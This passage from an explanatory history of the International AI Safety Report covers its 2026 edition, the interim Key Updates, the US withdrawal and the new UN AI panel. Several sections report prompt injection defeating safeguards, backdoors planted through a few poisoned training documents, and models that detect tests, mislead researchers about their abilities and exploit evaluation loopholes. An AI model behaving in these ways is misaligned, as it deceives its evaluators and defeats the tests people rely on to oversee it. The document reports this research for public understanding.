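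Detailed criticism of the full report as alarmist or too cautious is harder to find, probably partly because prominent people on both sides, such as Narayanan and Hinton, had contributed to it. Knott made mild criticisms in both directions. He saw "clearly diminishing returns" in the scaling curves, where the writers left the question open. He also doubted their suggestion that acting early is especially valuable for risks that emerge quickly, because he thought early action was better for all risks.

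The report's general answer to both complaints is what the writers call the "evidence dilemma". If governments act on thin evidence, their measures may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for proof, it may come too late. As a partial solution, the writers describe early warning systems and commitments that take effect only when tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. They leave governments to decide how much caution is appropriate.

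## The second edition and the change of leadership, February 2025 to December 2026

Planning for the second edition began in February 2025, within weeks of the first full report. Bengio stayed on as Chair, but new leaders took over the team under him. The team published two short updates before the second edition and narrowed the report's subject. The United States no longer supported the report when the second edition came out on 3 February 2026.

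### New lead writers

The 2026 report has no Scientific Lead. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) instead name two lead writers, Stephen Clare (an independent researcher) and Carina Prunkl (of Inria, the French national institute for computer science). Three chapter leads, four core writers and a writing group of 24 worked under them. Mindermann and Privitera appear separately as advisers to the Chair. According to a note, they held these posts during the planning phase, from February to July 2025, and then became consultants to the team.

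The Key Updates of October and November 2025 list Mindermann and Privitera in the writing group under a different title, "Interim Lead 2026". They most likely ran the preparations for the second edition until Clare and Prunkl took over around July, but no published document defines the title or explains the handover. The 2026 report no longer lists a Scientific Lead as the contact for questions about its content and gives only the secretariat's address.

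During the planning phase, Mindermann was also a writing coordinator of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a meeting of researchers at the Singapore Conference on AI in April 2025. It builds on the first full report and sorts AI safety research into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them after release. Agreement was probably easier to reach than on the report, because participants only had to accept that a question deserved study, while the report's contributors have to agree on what the existing studies show.

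Mindermann continued to take positions on policy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that independent auditors with access to confidential information should check AI companies' claims about safety and security. It calls on governments to require such audits when buying AI systems and to set up a body that oversees the auditors. Mindermann co-authored it with Bengio and eight of the 33 people who wrote the 2026 report. According to a note in the paper, being an author does not mean endorsing every claim. The paper came out a month before the report, which makes no policy proposals.

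### The Key Updates

OpenAI's o3 results arrived too late for the main text of the first full report, so Bengio had to address them in a personal note. The Key Updates gave the team a regular way to handle such news. Bengio explains in the foreword to the first update that important changes in AI can happen within months or even weeks, too fast for a yearly publication. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, made the same case to the public on the day that update came out.

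The first Key Update covered what AI could do and what this meant for several risks. The main change since January was that developers relied less on making models larger and more on training them with rewards for correct answers, which taught them to work through problems in steps. The best models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, had risen from under 5% to about 26%. In a year, the length of software tasks that AI could complete with a 50% success rate had risen from 18 minutes to over two hours, measured by how long a person would need.

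The writers also discussed the old dispute about whether models reason or only match patterns, and left it open, as the first full report had. They cited one study in which reasoning models failed above a certain level of complexity even with enough computing power, and another in which scores fell by up to 65% when researchers rephrased the questions. On a programming test designed to exclude problems that models might have memorised, the best model solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones.

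The second Key Update, in November, was about safeguards. Bengio and the writers reported that attackers who hide instructions in the material a model reads could still get past its defences about half the time, given ten attempts. As few as 250 malicious documents in the training data could give a model a hidden fault triggered by a particular phrase. However, at least 12 companies now had written frameworks for managing severe risks, more than twice as many as a year earlier.

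This speed seems to have reduced outside review. The first Key Update lists five researchers who commented, and the second lists three. The 2026 report lists 30 civil society organisations, 18 companies and dozens of individuals as reviewers. Light review is probably enough for test scores, which others can check, but riskier for questions on which experts disagree.

### Old rules, narrower scope

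The rules of February 2024 seem to have remained in force. The UK government's page for them records one change by October 2025, a new list of panel members, and no revised version appears to be public. However, the team added a step to the review process, in which outside specialists read early drafts of individual parts before the whole text went to the panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups. OpenAI, which had not been among the reviewers of the first full report, took part this time, but the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai did not.

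Bengio and colleagues also limited the 2026 report to "emerging risks", those arising at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bias, privacy, copyright and the environment no longer have their own chapters. This partly reversed the previous edition, which had given the environment much more space at Bengio's request. Bengio writes in the foreword that the change followed extensive consultation, and that careful analysis of emerging risks is especially useful because they are so uncertain. He also wanted to avoid duplicating the work of a new UN panel.

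The narrower scope made the text shorter, with the conclusion beginning on page 146, compared with page 214 in the first full report. It also gave loss of control a larger share of the chapters on particular risks, one of eight instead of one of thirteen. The second edition still covers jobs, scams and unreliable systems, but critics who think the project pays too much attention to extreme risks have a better case against it than against the first.

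The team also responded to the wide range of forecasts by using new research from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to describe more specific scenarios for 2030. If the trends of 2025 held, experts expected AI to complete well-defined software tasks that take a person several days. The team still judged that progress could slow, continue or accelerate dramatically, but readers could now compare at least one of these paths with actual progress.

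### The United States withdraws its support

Bengio confirmed on the day of publication that the United States had declined to support the 2026 report. He said American officials had commented on earlier versions but would not sign the final one. It is unclear whether they objected to the content or were avoiding international commitments in general. The United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January. The Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment.

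The decision seems to have come late. The official July 2025 list of panel members includes an American nominee, and both Key Updates still describe a panel from 30 countries. Bengio's February 2026 web page for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the number as 29, along with the UN, the OECD and the EU.

In its press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report says that a panel from "over 30 countries and international organisations" backs the report. The total exceeds 30 only if one counts the three organisations, but a hurried reader could easily take the phrase to mean more than 30 countries.

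"Backs" is also a strong word for nominating someone who comments on drafts, and the 2024 rules do not mention signing. International backing therefore mainly means that a government is willing to be named as a supporter. This still has some value, since otherwise the United States would have had little reason to refuse.

The loss of American support matters more politically than scientifically. Many of the writers and senior advisers work at American universities, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the text. But most of the leading AI companies are American, and the US government, which has the most direct power over them, has not backed the report. The report could go ahead without that backing, but in Bengio's view "the greater the consensus around the world, the better".

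Readers also cannot tell from the United States' departure which findings, if any, its government thought were wrong. Ireland's nominee, by contrast, stayed on the panel when he objected to the interim report, and readers could see exactly what he disputed.

### Loss of control in three editions

Loss of control means AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. All three editions treat this as a possible future event and separate what experts agree on from what they dispute.

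In May 2024 the interim report described broad agreement that existing systems were not capable enough to pose a significant risk of loss of control. Experts disagreed about future systems. Some thought loss of control was implausible, some thought it was likely, and others thought it was improbable but serious enough to deserve attention. There was no accepted method for estimating the probability, so the report could not settle the disagreement.

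The first full report kept both the agreement and the three groups, but the third group now saw a risk of "modest" likelihood, where the interim report had said "low". Changing one adjective is weak evidence that opinion had shifted. The full report did describe modest progress in abilities that such a scenario would require, such as programming and using computers autonomously.

The more important evidence came in 2025, when the first Key Update described a few studies in which models recognised that they were being tested and gave answers that misled researchers about their abilities or training objectives. According to the update, this evidence came mostly from laboratories, and its meaning for real use was very uncertain. The February 2026 report used firmer wording, listing among the year's main developments that it had become "more common" for models to distinguish tests from real use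 and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release.

The 2026 report kept the main conclusion that current systems lack the abilities needed for loss of control. New evidence changed its account of models' behaviour but did not resolve how likely loss of control is. The evidence also affects the point experts agree on, that current systems are too weak. Their confidence in this rests largely on tests, and it becomes harder to justify if models behave differently when they are being tested.

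Bengio put it more strongly in an interview with Transformer at the launch, saying that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" and that people could no longer be "in total denial" about them. The report's wording is compatible with his view, but also with that of a sceptic who accepts all of the studies and objects that misleading an evaluator in an experiment is far short of escaping human control.

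### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus on 26 August 2025. According to the United Nations, over 2,600 people from more than 140 countries applied. The Secretary-General recommended 40, and the General Assembly appointed all 40 in February 2026. No more than two members may have the same nationality, and they serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their governments. On 3 March they elected as co-chairs Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

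The panel must publish a report every year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military. Like the International AI Safety Report, this report may inform policy but not prescribe it. Amandeep Gill, who coordinates the panel's secretariat, is also the UN's nominee on Bengio's Expert Advisory Panel.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, four months after electing its co-chairs. It covers seven areas, including health, education, human rights, the environment and child safety. It therefore includes much of what the 2026 International AI Safety Report had dropped, as well as the education and human-rights questions that Ireland's nominee had raised in 2024. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also repeats the argument that Bengio's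 team calls the evidence dilemma.

Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio on "growing evidence of deceptive AI behavior". He said that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or in the hands of malicious users. Ressa said that the forces driving AI forward "are not the forces that will deliver its benefits".

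An earlier proposal would have given governments much more influence. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, responded in April 2025 to a draft of the UN resolution. They wrote for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where Mindermann is a research affiliate, though not an author of the proposal. They wanted a council of 40 countries to approve each annual report. The three arrangements differ mainly in what happens when people disagree:

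| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | Oxford proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text | Researchers appointed by the Chair | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly | A committee of 15 to 20 experts |
| What governments can do | Comment through their nominees | Neither review nor approve the findings | Approve the text, or change it by a two-thirds vote |
| Who settles a dispute | The Chair | Not explained | The council, by consensus or else a two-thirds vote |
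| Where dissent appears | In a footnote or appendix | Not explained | In a footnote by any council member |

In a council of 40, two-thirds means 27 votes, so it would take 14 countries to block a report, whereas a single country can block the summary of an IPCC report. Morse and colleagues argued that governments would be more likely to use and publicise a report they had approved, and that voting would be quick enough for a yearly schedule. They also wanted the experts to include every credible position, so readers could see how uncertain a question was.

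The proposal risks letting 27 governments rewrite a scientific finding against the advice of the committee that drafted it. It does not give the experts the role in negotiations that IPCC authors have, so a large enough majority would have more power over the text than governments have at the IPCC.

The UN did not adopt the proposed council. Its panel is more independent of governments than the council would have been and, unlike Bengio's report, does not give one person the final word. But the UN's description of the panel does not explain how 40 members with very different backgrounds agree on a text, or whether a member who disagrees can publish an objection, so readers cannot yet tell how much agreement lies behind a finding.

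The UN's broader membership has not solved the problem of American support either. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the United States took part only at working level in the July meeting in Geneva where the panel presented its report. The American speaker, a White House science adviser, emphasised AI adoption and economic growth.

### A third edition?

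It is unclear whether the International AI Safety Report will have a third edition. The British government says on its page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025* that future reports will appear on the project's own website, which suggests the series was meant to continue. But by early December 2026 there seemed to be no public announcement of a third edition or its leader. If the team kept to its earlier schedule, the report would be due in early 2027, shortly before the UN panel's next annual report, which is meant to inform a meeting in New York in May.
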